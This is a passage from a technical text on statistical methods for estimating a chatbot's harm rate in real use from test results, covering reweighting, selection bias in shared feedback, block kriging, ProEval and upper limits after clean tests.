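Test prompts and real prompts are more likely to have the same harm rate within a narrow group than within a broad one. The "ordinary" group covers recipes, homework and medical questions, so the developer might prefer to weight each topic separately. Prompts can also be grouped by difficulty. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrites test prompts in different writing styles, but could not produce a valid rewrite of every prompt. It grouped the original prompts by difficulty, measured as average performance across models, and reweighted the results to match the original mix of difficulty.

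Narrow groups have few items, though, so one reply can greatly change the estimate. If the 200 ordinary prompts are split into 20 topics of ten each, the topic with the single harmful reply has a harm rate of 10% and the other 19 have a rate of zero. The estimated harm rate for ordinary traffic is still 0.5% if that topic makes up 5% of the traffic, but it rises to 2.0% if the topic makes up 20%.

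Official statisticians face the same difficulty when they need figures for districts with few survey respondents. Their methods, known as small-area estimation, combine each group's own result with a prediction based on the other groups:

$$\tilde h_g = \gamma_g\,\hat h_g + (1-\gamma_g)\,m_g\;, \qquad \gamma_g = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_g^2/n_g}\,.$$

Here $m_g$ is the prediction, which may be the overall mean or the output of a regression on known features of the group. The variance of true group rates around their predictions is $\tau^2$, and $\sigma_g^2/n_g$ is the sampling variance of the group's own result. The fewer items a group has, the more its estimate moves from its own result towards the prediction.

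For rare harms, plugging in each group's observed variance fails. A topic with no harmful replies has an estimated variance of zero, so $\gamma_g=1$ and the estimate uses only the topic's ten items, ignoring the prediction. A beta-binomial model avoids this by treating the prediction as a set of earlier observations. If the overall rate of 0.5% counts as 100 earlier items, 0.5 of them harmful, the topic with one harmful reply in ten gets (0.5 + 1)/110, or 1.4%, and each of the others gets 0.5/110, or 0.45%. If the topic with the harmful reply makes up 20% of ordinary traffic and the others share the rest, the estimated ordinary harm rate is 0.64% instead of 2.0%.

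The value of 100 is made up, and one harmful reply could not determine it. If that topic really were dangerous, shrinking its estimate would hide most of the danger. The developer accepts some loss of accuracy on unusual topics to get a steadier average.

Fogliato and Akpinar (2024) tested this kind of compromise on language models' accuracy by topic in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*. Across several data sets, its estimates were consistently more precise than the topic's own average or the regression alone. Its confidence intervals were narrower than those from the topic averages, and their coverage was close to the nominal level. Accuracy on questions is usually far from 0% or 100%, so the results may not carry over to harm rates below 1%.

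The regression can also provide an estimate for a group with no data. Pajno, Carillo and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of satellite information to estimate agricultural carbon footprint*, needed figures for 254 farming areas in northern Italy from a survey of 2,791 farms. Some areas had 89 farms in the sample and others had none, so they added census and satellite data that covered the whole region. A developer could use features such as language or subject to predict the harm rate for an untested topic, but that prediction would depend entirely on the regression being right.

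### Importance weights

Importance weighting dispenses with groups and gives each prompt its own weight. *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) defines the ideal weight as the density of an input in deployment divided by its density in the labelled sample. For test item $i$ with features $x_i$,

$$w_i = \frac{p_{\text{use}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{test}}(x_i)}\;, \qquad \hat h_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i}{\sum_i w_i}\,,$$

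where $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. When the only feature is the prompt group, the weight is the group's traffic share divided by its test share. This gives 2.45 for ordinary prompts, 0.0475 for borderline ones and 0.005 for adversarial ones, and the estimate is again 0.63%.

In *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) state the two assumptions behind a reweighted estimate. Prompts with the same features must have the same distribution of outcomes in the test and in use. Every kind of prompt with a positive probability in use must also have a positive probability in the test, a condition called overlap. They derive a deployment-weighted score that also uses cheap grader labels to reduce variance, much as PPI++ does, but their experiments cover only performance within groups.

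Evaluators don't know the density of real prompts, so they have to estimate the ratio. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) fits one generative model to the prompts of a coding benchmark and another to those of a target benchmark. It then uses the two models to weight known results and predict the score on the target. A simpler method is to train a classifier to distinguish real prompts from test prompts, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a test prompt a probability $c$ of being real, that prompt's weight is $c/(1-c)$.

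Benchmark prompts are often easy to tell apart from real ones, and the weights then become extreme. Suppose the classifier gives five of the 500 test prompts a 99% chance of being real and the other 495 a 1% chance. Five prompts then carry 99% of the total weight. The usual warning sign is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}\,,$$

which is 500 when all weights are equal and about 5 in this example. For the chatbot's three group weights it is 208. That seems healthy next to a relative error of 78%, but the formula takes no account of how rare harm is. A random sample of 208 prompts with a harm rate of 0.63% would contain only 1.3 harmful replies on average.

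A high effective sample size does not prove that two distributions overlap. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) applied importance weights to one model's logged replies, rather than to prompts, to estimate how well another model would do. Stabilising the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the data to over 80%, but the method still ranked pairs of models correctly only 47% of the time. Generating new replies and scoring them with a calibrated grader ranked pairs correctly 94% of the time. They attribute the failure to poor coverage, because when the new model differed meaningfully from the logged one, only 19% to 49% of the logged replies fell in the range typical of the new model.

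### Kinds of use with no test items

The effective sample size depends only on the items in the test, so a missing kind of use doesn't affect it. If all 500 of the chatbot's prompts had been ordinary, every weight would be equal and the effective sample size would be 500. The estimate would still omit the borderline and adversarial traffic, which contributes 0.14 of the 0.63 points. Reweighting can't correct this omission because the test would have no results for that traffic.

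*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* shows that, in principle, a model can pass a test and still fail most of its users if harm occurs only in a region of prompts that is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all real use. The paper's comparison of AdvBench and HarmBench with LMSYS-Chat-1M suggests that this is a practical concern. The gap in vocabulary described earlier also appeared when the paper compared prompts by meaning, using a language model's numerical representations of sentences. Benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.19 to one another and 0.055 to the real queries. The two benchmarks were also about as far from each other as from the real queries, so using both would not ensure good coverage.

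Some of this gap is unavoidable, since prompts on one theme will resemble each other more than they resemble a varied collection of chats. The real queries also represent ordinary users, not attackers. According to the paper, there is no known large public collection of real attacks to compare with the benchmarks, and building one is more urgent than enlarging them. Uncertainty about attackers has little effect on the chatbot's estimated average, which would rise only from 0.63% to 0.70% even if every real attack succeeded. An average weighted by severity could rise much more.

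Data from real chats can also have gaps. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) used internal features of Llama 3.1 8B to measure which concepts a set of prompts covers. In data from Chatbot Arena, step-by-step mathematics was among the best-covered concepts, and rejecting inappropriate requests was among the worst covered.

A developer who knows the size of a gap can still bound its effect. Let $u$ be the share of traffic with no corresponding test items and $h_c$ the harm rate in the rest. The harm rate in the uncovered part must lie between 0 and 1, so

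$$(1-u)\,h_c \;\le\; B \;\le\; (1-u)\,h_c+u\,.$$

Suppose 1% of the chatbot's traffic is in languages that the test omits, and the harm rate for the rest is 0.63%. The harm rate in the omitted languages could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the average over all traffic is between 0.62% and 1.62%, ignoring sampling error. Using the earlier interval of 0.2% to 2.9% for the covered languages widens the range to 0.2% to 3.9%. Testing more prompts in those languages would reduce the sampling error but not the one percentage point of uncertainty from the omitted languages.

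The upper bound assumes that every uncovered reply is harmful, which is rarely plausible. If the developer can justify capping the harm rate for uncovered replies at 25%, the rate for adversarial prompts, the upper bound before sampling error falls from 1.62% to 0.87%. For rarer harms, even a tiny gap in coverage can matter. With a covered harm rate of 50 per 100,000, an untested 0.1% of traffic could triple the average if every reply in it were harmful.

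### Records that users choose to provide

Collecting results from real traffic avoids the problem of invented prompts, but the records may be unrepresentative in another way. Developers often have ratings from users who chose to give them, or conversations that users agreed to share. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact expression for the error of an average computed from such records. Suppose $n$ of a block's $N$ replies are on record, and let $f=n/N$. Then

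$$\bar y_n - \bar y_N = \rho\,\times\,\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\,\times\,\sigma\,,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the harm labels over the whole block. The factor $\rho$ is the correlation, across all $N$ replies, between being harmful and being on record. It measures selection bias separately from the amount of data.

With a simple random sample, $\rho$ varies around zero with a typical size of $1/\sqrt{N-1}$. With self-selected records, it can settle at a nonzero value, and the records are then only as informative as about $\frac{f}{1-f}\cdot\frac{1}{\rho^2}$ random observations. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it in a survey before the 2016 US election. At that correlation, responses from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be as informative as a random sample of about 400.

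Suppose the chatbot gives a million replies in a month, of which 0.63% are harmful. Users share 10% of the harmless replies but only 8% of the harmful ones, perhaps out of embarrassment. The developer receives almost 100,000 replies and estimates a harm rate of 0.50%, with a standard error of 0.02 points. That estimate is 0.13 points too low. The correlation between a reply being harmful and being shared is only −0.0053, but it makes the estimate only about as accurate as one from 4,000 randomly sampled replies. If traffic grew tenfold and users behaved the same way, the developer would have almost a million shared replies and a much narrower confidence interval, but the estimate would still be about 0.50%.

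Weighting may help, but unequal weights increase the error unless they reduce the correlation enough to compensate. This follows from Meng's version of the identity for weighted averages, in which the middle factor becomes $\sqrt{(1-f+\mathrm{CV}^2)/f}$, where $\mathrm{CV}$ is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) groups feedback on a language model by topic and combines a hierarchical model with poststratification. Weighting by topic can correct for users who give more feedback on some topics than on others. It can't, on its own, correct the bias that arises if users within a topic are more likely to respond after a bad reply.

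The developer cannot estimate $\rho$ from the shared replies, because they contain no information about the replies that users kept private. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) makes the same point about surveys, where calculating the correlation requires an outside figure for the true rate, which may itself contain errors. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to critics of large online surveys, objects that the framework accounts only for sampling bias and that the calculated correlation can change without a change in who responds. For the chatbot, it could change because the grader became stricter. If the developer can obtain correct labels for a random sample of the month's conversations, it can estimate the selection bias by comparing the sample's harm rate with that of the shared replies. A sample of more than about 4,000 replies would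 also estimate the month's average more accurately than the 100,000 shared replies do.

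## Estimating a block average when errors are correlated

Suppose a developer cannot grade a month's traffic, so it fits a model to estimate each request's chance of drawing a harmful reply and averages the estimates over all one million requests. The estimate for a single request is typically off by 2 percentage points. If these errors have an average correlation of 0.05, the standard error of the average is about 0.45 points. This is more than 200 times the 0.002 points obtained by dividing 2 by the square root of a million, a calculation that assumes the errors are uncorrelated.

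Let $e_j$ be the error for use $j$ (the predicted chance minus the true chance), and let every error have mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The error of the average is the average of the errors, so its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{1}{N^2}\Bigl[\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(e_j)+2\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(e_i,e_j)\Bigr]=\frac{\sigma^2}{N}+\frac{N-1}{N}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2\,,$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation over all pairs of different uses. With $\sigma=2$, $N$ = 1,000,000 and $\bar\rho=0.05$, the first term is 0.000004 and the second is 0.2. The square root of their sum is 0.447. This is the design effect again, applied to errors of prediction instead of harm labels, so more traffic does not help. A million errors with this correlation are worth only 20 independent ones.

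An average correlation of 0.05 would arise if every error combined a shared part, with a standard deviation of 0.45 points, and an individual part with a standard deviation of 1.95. The individual parts cancel out over a million uses and the shared part remains. A shared error is easy to imagine. The developer may have fitted the model to last month's chatbot, and this month's version may refuse slightly less often on every subject. (Independent luck in the replies gives the monthly average a standard deviation of only 0.008 points at a harm rate of 0.63%, which is small enough to ignore.)

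Makers of environmental maps face the same problem when they add up predictions for millions of map cells. Wadoux and Heuvelink (2023), in *Uncertainty of spatial averages and totals of natural resource maps*, list prominent studies that treated the errors in different cells as independent. Other studies make the opposite mistake and average the standard deviations, as if the errors were perfectly correlated, which would give the chatbot's developer an error of 2 points. Wadoux and Heuvelink (2025), in *Scientists yet to consider spatial correlation in assessing uncertainty of spatial averages and totals*, simulated 1,000 error maps. Averaging over 129,600 square kilometres instead of 100 removed 99.9% of the variance when errors were uncorrelated, but only 91.6% when nearby errors were strongly correlated.

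### Block kriging

Mining companies faced this problem early because they had to decide whether to dig out whole blocks of rock based on drill cores a few centimetres wide. Statisticians call the area or volume to which a value refers its support, so inferring a block's average from cores is a change of support. Kriging predicts unmeasured values as weighted averages of measured ones, with weights that depend on how strongly values at different places are correlated. Pearse, Cressie and Gunawan (2024), in *Optimal prediction of positive-valued spatial processes*, credit these systems of weights to Matheron's work of 1962. Block kriging, which predicts the average over a block, followed in the 1970s and is still routinely used. For example, Maranzano, Colombo and colleagues (2026), in *SCARFACE*, used it to turn gridded weather and pollution data into averages for 256 farming areas in northern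 Italy.

The method starts from the observation that ore grades close together tend to be alike. The covariance function $C(h)$ gives the covariance between two values at distance $h$. Geostatisticians often work with the variogram instead, which is half the average squared difference between two such values:

$$\gamma(h)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Z(s)-Z(s+h))^2\bigr]=C(0)-C(h)\,.$$

The second equality requires the mean and variance to be the same everywhere and the covariance to depend only on distance, an assumption called second-order stationarity. The variogram typically rises with distance until it levels off at a distance called the range. Its value there, the sill, equals the variance of single values. A jump near distance zero, the nugget, reflects measurement error and variation over distances shorter than the sample spacing. To estimate the curve, a geologist sorts pairs of samples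 into distance bands, averages half the squared difference in each band, and fits a smooth function to the averages.

Let the block $B$ contain the points $s_1,\dots,s_N$. Two averages of the covariance function link single points to the block:

$$C(s_i,B)=\frac1N\sum_{j}C(s_i,s_j)\;,\qquad C(B,B)=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j}\sum_{k}C(s_j,s_k)\,.$$

The point-to-block covariance $C(s_i,B)$ measures how strongly a sample at $s_i$ varies with the block average. The block-to-block covariance $C(B,B)$ is the variance of the block average before sampling. For a continuous block of rock, the sums become integrals.

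The prediction is $\hat B=\sum_i\lambda_i z_i$, where $z_i$ is the measured value at sample point $i$. If the weights $\lambda_i$ add up to 1, the prediction is unbiased whatever the unknown mean is. The variance of its error is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat B-B)=C(B,B)-2\sum_i\lambda_i\,C(s_i,B)+\sum_i\sum_j\lambda_i\lambda_j\,C(s_i,s_j)\,.$$

Minimising this variance gives one equation per sample, plus the constraint:

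$$\sum_j\lambda_j\,C(s_i,s_j)+\nu=C(s_i,B)\;\text{ for each } i\;,\qquad \sum_j\lambda_j=1\,,$$

where $\nu$ is a Lagrange multiplier that enforces the constraint. Samples that correlate strongly with the block get more weight, and samples that largely duplicate one another share theirs.

### Three points worked by hand

Suppose a block consists of three points on a line, at 0, 1 and 2. The company has measured the two outer points without noise. The covariance is $C(h)=e^{-h}$, so each value has variance 1, and the mean is unknown. By symmetry the weights are ½ and ½. The covariances are $e^{-1}=0.368$ between neighbours and $e^{-2}=0.135$ between the outer points, which gives

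- block-to-block covariance: (3 + 4 × 0.368 + 2 × 0.135)/9 = 0.527
- point-to-block covariance for each outer point: (1 + 0.368 + 0.135)/3 = 0.501
- variance of the weighted average: (1 + 0.135)/2 = 0.568

The variance of the prediction error is 0.527 − 2 × 0.501 + 0.568, which is 0.092 when computed from unrounded values, so the standard error is 0.30. A shorter calculation gives the same result. The company already knows two of the three values, so the only error is in the prediction of the middle one, which has a standard error of 0.91. The middle value makes up a third of the block average, so the standard error of the average is a third of 0.91, or 0.30.

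If the company instead wanted the mean of the process that produced the ore, the best estimate would be the same average of the two outer values, with a standard error of √0.568, or 0.75. Measuring the middle point as well would reduce the standard error for the block to zero, but would reduce the standard error for the process mean only to 0.72.

Correlation reduces the error for the block average but increases it for the process mean. If the three values were independent, the standard errors would be 0.41 for the block and 0.71 for the process mean. Correlation makes the middle value easier to predict from its neighbours, but it also makes the two measurements partly repeat each other, so together they provide less information about the process. Correlation between replies can therefore make a developer's estimate of October's average harm more accurate, while making an estimate of the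 long-run rate less accurate.

### Random sampling

A random sample of the block avoids the need for a correlation model. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) describes the two frameworks survey statisticians use. In design-based inference, the population is fixed and only the choice of units is random. In model-based inference, the values themselves are random draws from some distribution. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) contrasts early examples of the two views in Bowley, who wrote in 1926 of samples from a universe of $N$ persons or things, and Student, who in 1908 assumed an indefinitely large population that need not exist.

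The design-based approach works even when replies are correlated, because the sampler chooses each reply without regard to the others. Suppose one viral jailbreak produced 500 nearly identical harmful replies in October. On average, a simple random sample of October's replies contains them in proportion to their number, and the usual standard error is still valid for October's average.

A small random sample with correct labels can estimate the harm rate as precisely as a million correlated predictions. At a harm rate of 0.63%, 10,000 randomly chosen replies with correct labels give a standard error of 0.08 points. The developer would need only about 310 such replies to match the 0.45 points from the million correlated predictions. A sample that small would contain about two harmful replies, so its interval would need one of the small-sample methods.

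Wadoux and Heuvelink say design-based inference requires that every unit have a nonzero chance of selection and that the sampler be able to work out that chance. A benchmark of hand-written prompts meets neither condition, and before a release there is no traffic to sample. Similarly, nobody has a random sample of the plant mass in the Congo basin, so Wadoux and Heuvelink had to rely on a model.

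### Block kriging with a finite number of uses

Traditional block kriging lacks a finite population correction because it treats a block as a continuous volume. If the company in the example measures all three points and applies the traditional formula to the whole line from 0 to 2, it gets a standard error of 0.28. The formula allows for unmeasured rock between the points, but if the block consists of only those three points, the correct standard error is zero.

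Ver Hoef developed a finite-population version in papers from 2000 and 2008. According to *Estimating Abundance from Counts in Large Data Sets of Irregularly-Spaced Plots*, it had proper confidence intervals in a variety of situations. The general idea is to keep the graded values and predict only the rest. *Finite Population Survey Sampling* (2023) writes the predictions for the unsampled units as

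$$\hat y_u=X_u\beta+V_{us}V_s^{-1}\,(y_s-X_s\beta)\,.$$

Here $y_s$ is the vector of sampled values, $X_s$ and $X_u$ contain the known features of the sampled and unsampled units, and $\beta$ is the vector of regression coefficients. $V_s$ is the covariance matrix of the sampled values, and $V_{us}$ contains the covariances between the unsampled and sampled values. Each prediction is a regression estimate plus an adjustment for how far neighbouring sampled values are from their own regression estimates.

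The sample need not be random, but the method of choosing it must carry no further information about the unsampled values, a condition statisticians call ignorability. Red-teamers, the testers who try to provoke harmful replies, often break this condition by probing further wherever they have already found harm. The model would then be fitted to an unusually dangerous set of prompts and could overestimate harm elsewhere. *Correcting spatial Gaussian process parameter and prediction variance estimation under informative sampling* (2021) studies how the choice of sample also affects the estimated variogram and the kriging variance. Fairly few ready-made tools exist for this setting. *Bayesian Inference for Finite Populations Under Spatial Process Settings* (2019) found the literature on it much sparser than the literature on small-area estimation.

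### Monte Carlo integration of correlated errors

Many developers would rather predict harm with a neural network or another machine-learning model than with kriging. Wadoux and Heuvelink propose a way to find the error of the block average for any model that reports an error for each prediction. Applied to the chatbot, it would go as follows:

1. For every request $j$ in the block, predict the chance of harm and the standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of the prediction's error.
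2. Grade some requests that the model did not see in training, and divide each prediction error by its standard deviation.
3. Fit a function $\rho(h)$ for the correlation between these standardised errors at distance $h$.
4. Draw pairs of requests at random from the block, calculate $\sigma_j\,\sigma_k\,\rho(h_{jk})$ for each pair, and average the results. This average is the variance of the block's error.

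A million requests form about 500 billion pairs, but Wadoux and Heuvelink found that 10,000 random pairs gave stable results in their application. Standardising the errors lets their size vary from place to place, so the method needs a weaker form of stationarity than ordinary kriging. But it doesn't use nearby measured errors to improve the block estimate, so its standard errors are larger than those from block kriging.

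One test of the method used a map of plant mass in the Congo basin, with almost 60,000 data points. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, gave a total of 41,866 million tonnes with a standard deviation of 1,713. A regression with smooth curves gave 46,791 with a standard deviation of 2,365. Each total lies outside the other's 95% interval, though the random forest's does so only narrowly. The method measures the error of a given model but cannot account for the choice of model, which here changed the total by more than either standard deviation.

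The same example shows how much a weak correlation over long distances can matter. For the random forest, the fitted variogram had a nugget of 0.72, a component of 0.16 with a range of 3.4 kilometres, and a component of 0.03 with a range of 2,245 kilometres. Over a whole river basin, the nugget and the short-range component average out almost completely, so nearly all the error in the total must come from the long-range component, which makes up only 3% of the variance.

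The developer could easily miss such a component. Suppose the chatbot's traffic is split evenly among 100 topics, and prediction errors have a correlation of 0.5 within a topic and zero between topics. Only 1% of pairs share a topic, so the average correlation is 0.005 and the standard error is 0.14 points. If the correlation between topics is actually 0.02, the average correlation rises to 0.025 and the standard error to 0.31 points.

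A variogram cannot detect an error that is the same for every use, because it is built from differences between errors, and the shared part cancels. In the opening example, if the correlation of 0.05 came entirely from a shared error, the variogram would show no correlation, and the method would return about 0.002 points. Held-out data from the same source as the training data would not help, since the model has been fitted to the average level of that source. The developer would need correct labels from the traffic itself, or records of how far off similar predictions were in several earlier months.

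### Hierarchical and Gaussian-process models

Hierarchical models separate what the evaluator observes from the process behind it. Pearse and colleagues describe three layers: a data model for measurement error, a process model for how the true values vary, and, in a fully Bayesian analysis, a prior distribution for the parameters. The process is often a Gaussian process, which means that its values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. For harm, a suitable model is

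$$\log\frac{p(s)}{1-p(s)}=\beta_0+x(s)^{\mathsf T}\beta+W(s)\,,$$

where $p(s)$ is the chance of harm at point $s$, $x(s)$ holds known features of the prompt and $W$ is a Gaussian process. Chacón-Montalván, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial Latent Gaussian Modelling with Change of Support*, develop models of this family for data that refer to areas of different sizes.

As with the simpler mixed model, the developer has to convert log-odds into probabilities before averaging over the block, or the estimate of harm will be too low.

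Ordinary kriging treats the fitted covariance function as exactly right. A fully Bayesian model also allows for uncertainty in the function's parameters. Another option is a parametric bootstrap, which simulates many data sets from the fitted model and repeats the analysis on each. Pajno and colleagues used one so that their final estimates for Italian farming areas would reflect the uncertainty from converting satellite grids into area averages. Neither approach helps if the form of the model is wrong.

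Computation is another obstacle, because averaging covariances over blocks requires double integrals. Chacón-Montalván and colleagues note that users often approximate these integrals at random points without discussing the approximation error. In *Rapid Numerical Approximation Method for Integrated Covariance Functions over Irregular Data Regions*, Simonson, Nychka and Bandyopadhyay (2021) speed up the calculation with Fourier transforms on a regular grid. This works on a two-dimensional map, but a regular grid is impossible in the hundreds of dimensions that computers use to represent text.

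A full predictive distribution also lets the developer choose what to report. Kriging minimises squared error, which treats over- and underestimates alike. Pearse and colleagues give the example of a flood forecast, where predicting too little water is far worse than predicting too much. If underestimating harm is nine times as bad as overestimating it by the same amount, the best single estimate is the 90th percentile of the predictive distribution. In the three-point example with normal errors, that is 0.39 above the kriging prediction.

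Most of these methods are designed for typical values, as Fagnant, Schedler and Ensor (2023) point out in *Spatial-Temporal Extreme Modeling for Point-to-Area Random Effects (PARE)*. To study flood risk around Houston, they needed to estimate extreme rainfall over whole regions, so they fitted a distribution for extremes at each rain gauge before combining gauges. An average weighted by severity may depend on a few very serious harms, which a model fitted to ordinary replies would describe poorly.

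| Approach | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Known, positive chances of selection for every use in the block | No traffic exists yet; the sample leaves out some uses |
| Block kriging | Distances, a variogram and stationarity | Wrong variogram; no correction for a finite block |
| Finite-population block kriging | The same, plus the position of every use | Testers chose prompts because they expected harm |
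| Monte Carlo integration | An error for each prediction, and graded cases outside the training data | Misses shared errors and the choice of prediction model |
| Hierarchical or Gaussian-process model | A full probability model and heavy computation | Wrong model form; too few harms to fit it |

### From locations to prompts

To krige prompts, the developer needs a way to measure the distance between them. The usual candidate is the distance between their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Given embeddings for all of October's requests, the developer can use the formulas for point-to-block and block-to-block covariance unchanged.

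But questions with similar meanings do not always have similar chances of harm. Asking which household chemicals are dangerous to mix is close in meaning to asking how to poison someone with them, but a chatbot may answer the first safely and the second harmfully. Ore grades can also change abruptly, for example at a geological fault, but geologists can often map the fault. No one has mapped the boundaries where a chatbot's refusals stop working, and a jailbreak may cross one by adding a few words.

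Suppose the three points in the example are prompts, and the outer two get harmless replies. Kriging predicts no harm from the middle prompt. If that prompt is on the far side of such a boundary and always elicits harm, a third of the block is harmful. The standard error does not reflect this mistake, because with a fixed covariance function the kriging variance depends only on the samples' locations, not their values.

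Yes/no labels also make the variogram hard to estimate. Half the squared difference between two labels is ½ if they differ and 0 if they agree, so the variogram at any distance is half the probability that two prompts that far apart have different labels. At least two harmful replies are needed to tell whether harms cluster. The chatbot's benchmark has 38, but only one came from an ordinary prompt, so its data cannot show whether harms cluster among ordinary prompts, which make up 98% of real traffic.

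If a real request is too far from every test prompt to be correlated with any of them, ordinary kriging predicts the estimated mean of the test prompts. The earlier comparison of AdvBench and HarmBench with real chats suggests that such long distances are common. For the chatbot, the prediction would be close to 7.6%, whereas reweighting by prompt group gave 0.63%. The developer can reduce this error by fitting a separate mean for each group, but the estimate then depends mostly on the group means and little on the distances.

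Engineers who estimate failure probabilities have an easier version of this task. *AK-MCS-C2* (2026) applies kriging to a continuous function that determines when a structure fails, and calibrates the result using the kriging model's errors on left-out points. A developer could similarly model a continuous quantity, such as the share of harmful replies in 50 attempts at each prompt. This would reduce the noise from single replies, but it would not make the chance of harm change smoothly between prompts.

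### ProEval and the evidence on language models

No published study appears to have validated block kriging, or an equivalent method, for predicting average harm in a language model's real use. The closest work comes from Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, a Google DeepMind project that estimates a model's average score on a benchmark from a small number of its items. ProEval fits a Gaussian process to scores and averages its predictions over all $M$ items. The variance of that average is

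$$\mathrm{Var}(S\mid D_t)\approx\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{j}\sum_{k}k_t(x_j,x_k)\,,$$

where $S$ is the average score, $D_t$ holds the $t$ results observed so far, and $k_t(x_j,x_k)$ is the covariance that remains between items $j$ and $k$ after those results. This is a block-to-block covariance, so ProEval amounts to block kriging with the mean treated as known. It chooses each new item to reduce this variance as much as possible.

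Huang and colleagues compared several ways of measuring how similar two items are. One used raw text embeddings, and another used embeddings tuned on earlier evaluation results. The most successful ignored the text and used other language models' scores on the same items, so two questions counted as similar if the same models failed both. The table gives the error in Gemini 2.5 Flash's estimated failure rate on the four safety benchmarks when each method could use 1% of the items. The last row covers all nine benchmarks in the comparison.

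| Benchmark | Random sampling | Raw embeddings | Tuned embeddings | Other models' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 10.0 points | 17.8 | 25.3 | 6.7 |
| DIVE (images) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| Jigsaw | 5.3 | 4.8 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| ToxicChat | 6.4 | 12.5 | 9.9 | 0.2 |
| Benchmarks on which it beat random sampling | – | 2 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

Raw embeddings, which would be the easiest to obtain for real traffic, usually did worse than picking items at random. In a different test, which used no earlier results from the target model or the benchmark, they beat random sampling on six of the nine benchmarks. The random sampling results are averages over five runs, and the results for ProEval's chosen items have no stated spread, so small differences in the table may not be meaningful.

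The choice of distance also had large and erratic effects. Blending the embedding of each ToxicChat question with that of the model's own reasoning reduced the error from 12.5 points to 0.1, but appending the reasoning to the question before embedding it raised the error on MMLU from 8.0 points to 27.2. A developer who could not check the answer would not have known which distance to choose.

Scores from other models worked well, but to get them for real traffic, the developer would have to run several older models on the same requests and grade the replies. The older models must also resemble the new one. In one experiment, including dissimilar models increased the error by up to 100 times. ProEval therefore groups models by their results on other benchmarks, and gives no estimate if the new model's group has fewer than three members.

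The variance is also less trustworthy than the estimates. With scores from 15 earlier models, the estimated covariance matrix can describe at most 14 independent patterns of success and failure across thousands of items. If the new model fails in a way that none of the others did, the Gaussian process assigns that pattern zero probability. Huang and colleagues judge the estimates by their absolute error and by the number of items needed to come within 1 point of the truth. Neither measure tests whether intervals based on the variance contain the truth as often as they should.

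ProEval also treats yes/no scores as normally distributed, because this keeps the calculations exact. The researchers tried a Gaussian-process classifier, which is designed for yes/no data. Its errors were 16.5 points on the reasoning test StrategyQA and 5.2 on the maths test SVAMP, compared with 6.2 and 6.5 for random sampling. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also models yes/no success with a Gaussian process over prompt embeddings, but uses it to decide how many attempts to make at each training prompt, not to estimate an average.

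Even ProEval's good results concern a different task from the chatbot developer's. On the safety benchmarks, the language models rated content and were scored on whether they agreed with people, so a failure was a wrong rating rather than a harmful reply. Those failures were also far more common than harms in ordinary traffic. An error of 0.2 percentage points is small for a failure rate of 20%, but about a third of the chatbot's estimated harm rate of 0.63%.

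Validating such a method on real traffic would require many blocks with known averages. Wadoux and Heuvelink point out that, for maps, a block covering the whole study area provides only one true value to compare with the prediction. The developer could use smaller blocks, such as one topic in one week, and count how often the method's intervals contain the average from a large random sample of the block. But that would mainly test the correlation between similar requests, whereas the error for a whole month depends more on weak correlations across all topics.

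A developer who can grade a random sample of traffic can still use the predictions to make the sample's estimate more precise, as in prediction-powered inference. If the predictions explain 20% of the variance in harm labels, the standard error from 10,000 graded replies falls from 0.08 points to 0.07, and the confidence interval stays valid even if the correlation model is wrong. Before release, no such sample exists, but the developer can at least show how the standard error depends on the unknown correlation. With an error of 2 points per prediction, the standard error of the monthly average is 0.2 points if the average correlation is 0.01, and 0.9 points if it is 0.2.

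## Estimating rates of harms too rare to appear in the sample

Every method so far needs at least a few harmful replies in the sample. Tests for the most serious harms, such as usable instructions for a nerve agent, often find none. Suppose the chatbot's developer grades 520 replies, drawn independently from real traffic, and none contains such instructions. The observed rate is 0%, but the true rate could still be thousands of harmful replies per million uses.

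### The upper limit after a clean test

If the true harm rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent replies are all harmless is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper confidence limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}\,.$$

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. For 520 replies, the exact limit is 0.574%, and the rule of three gives 0.577%. If the true rate were higher than the exact limit, more than 95% of 520-reply tests would find at least one harmful reply.

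Over a million uses, a rate of 0.57% means about 5,700 harmful replies, but the same test result is consistent with none. To bring the limit down to one harmful reply per million uses, the developer would need about three million clean replies. The limit applies only to harm that the grader would flag. If the grader catches 60% of harmful replies, the limit on the true rate rises to 0.96%.

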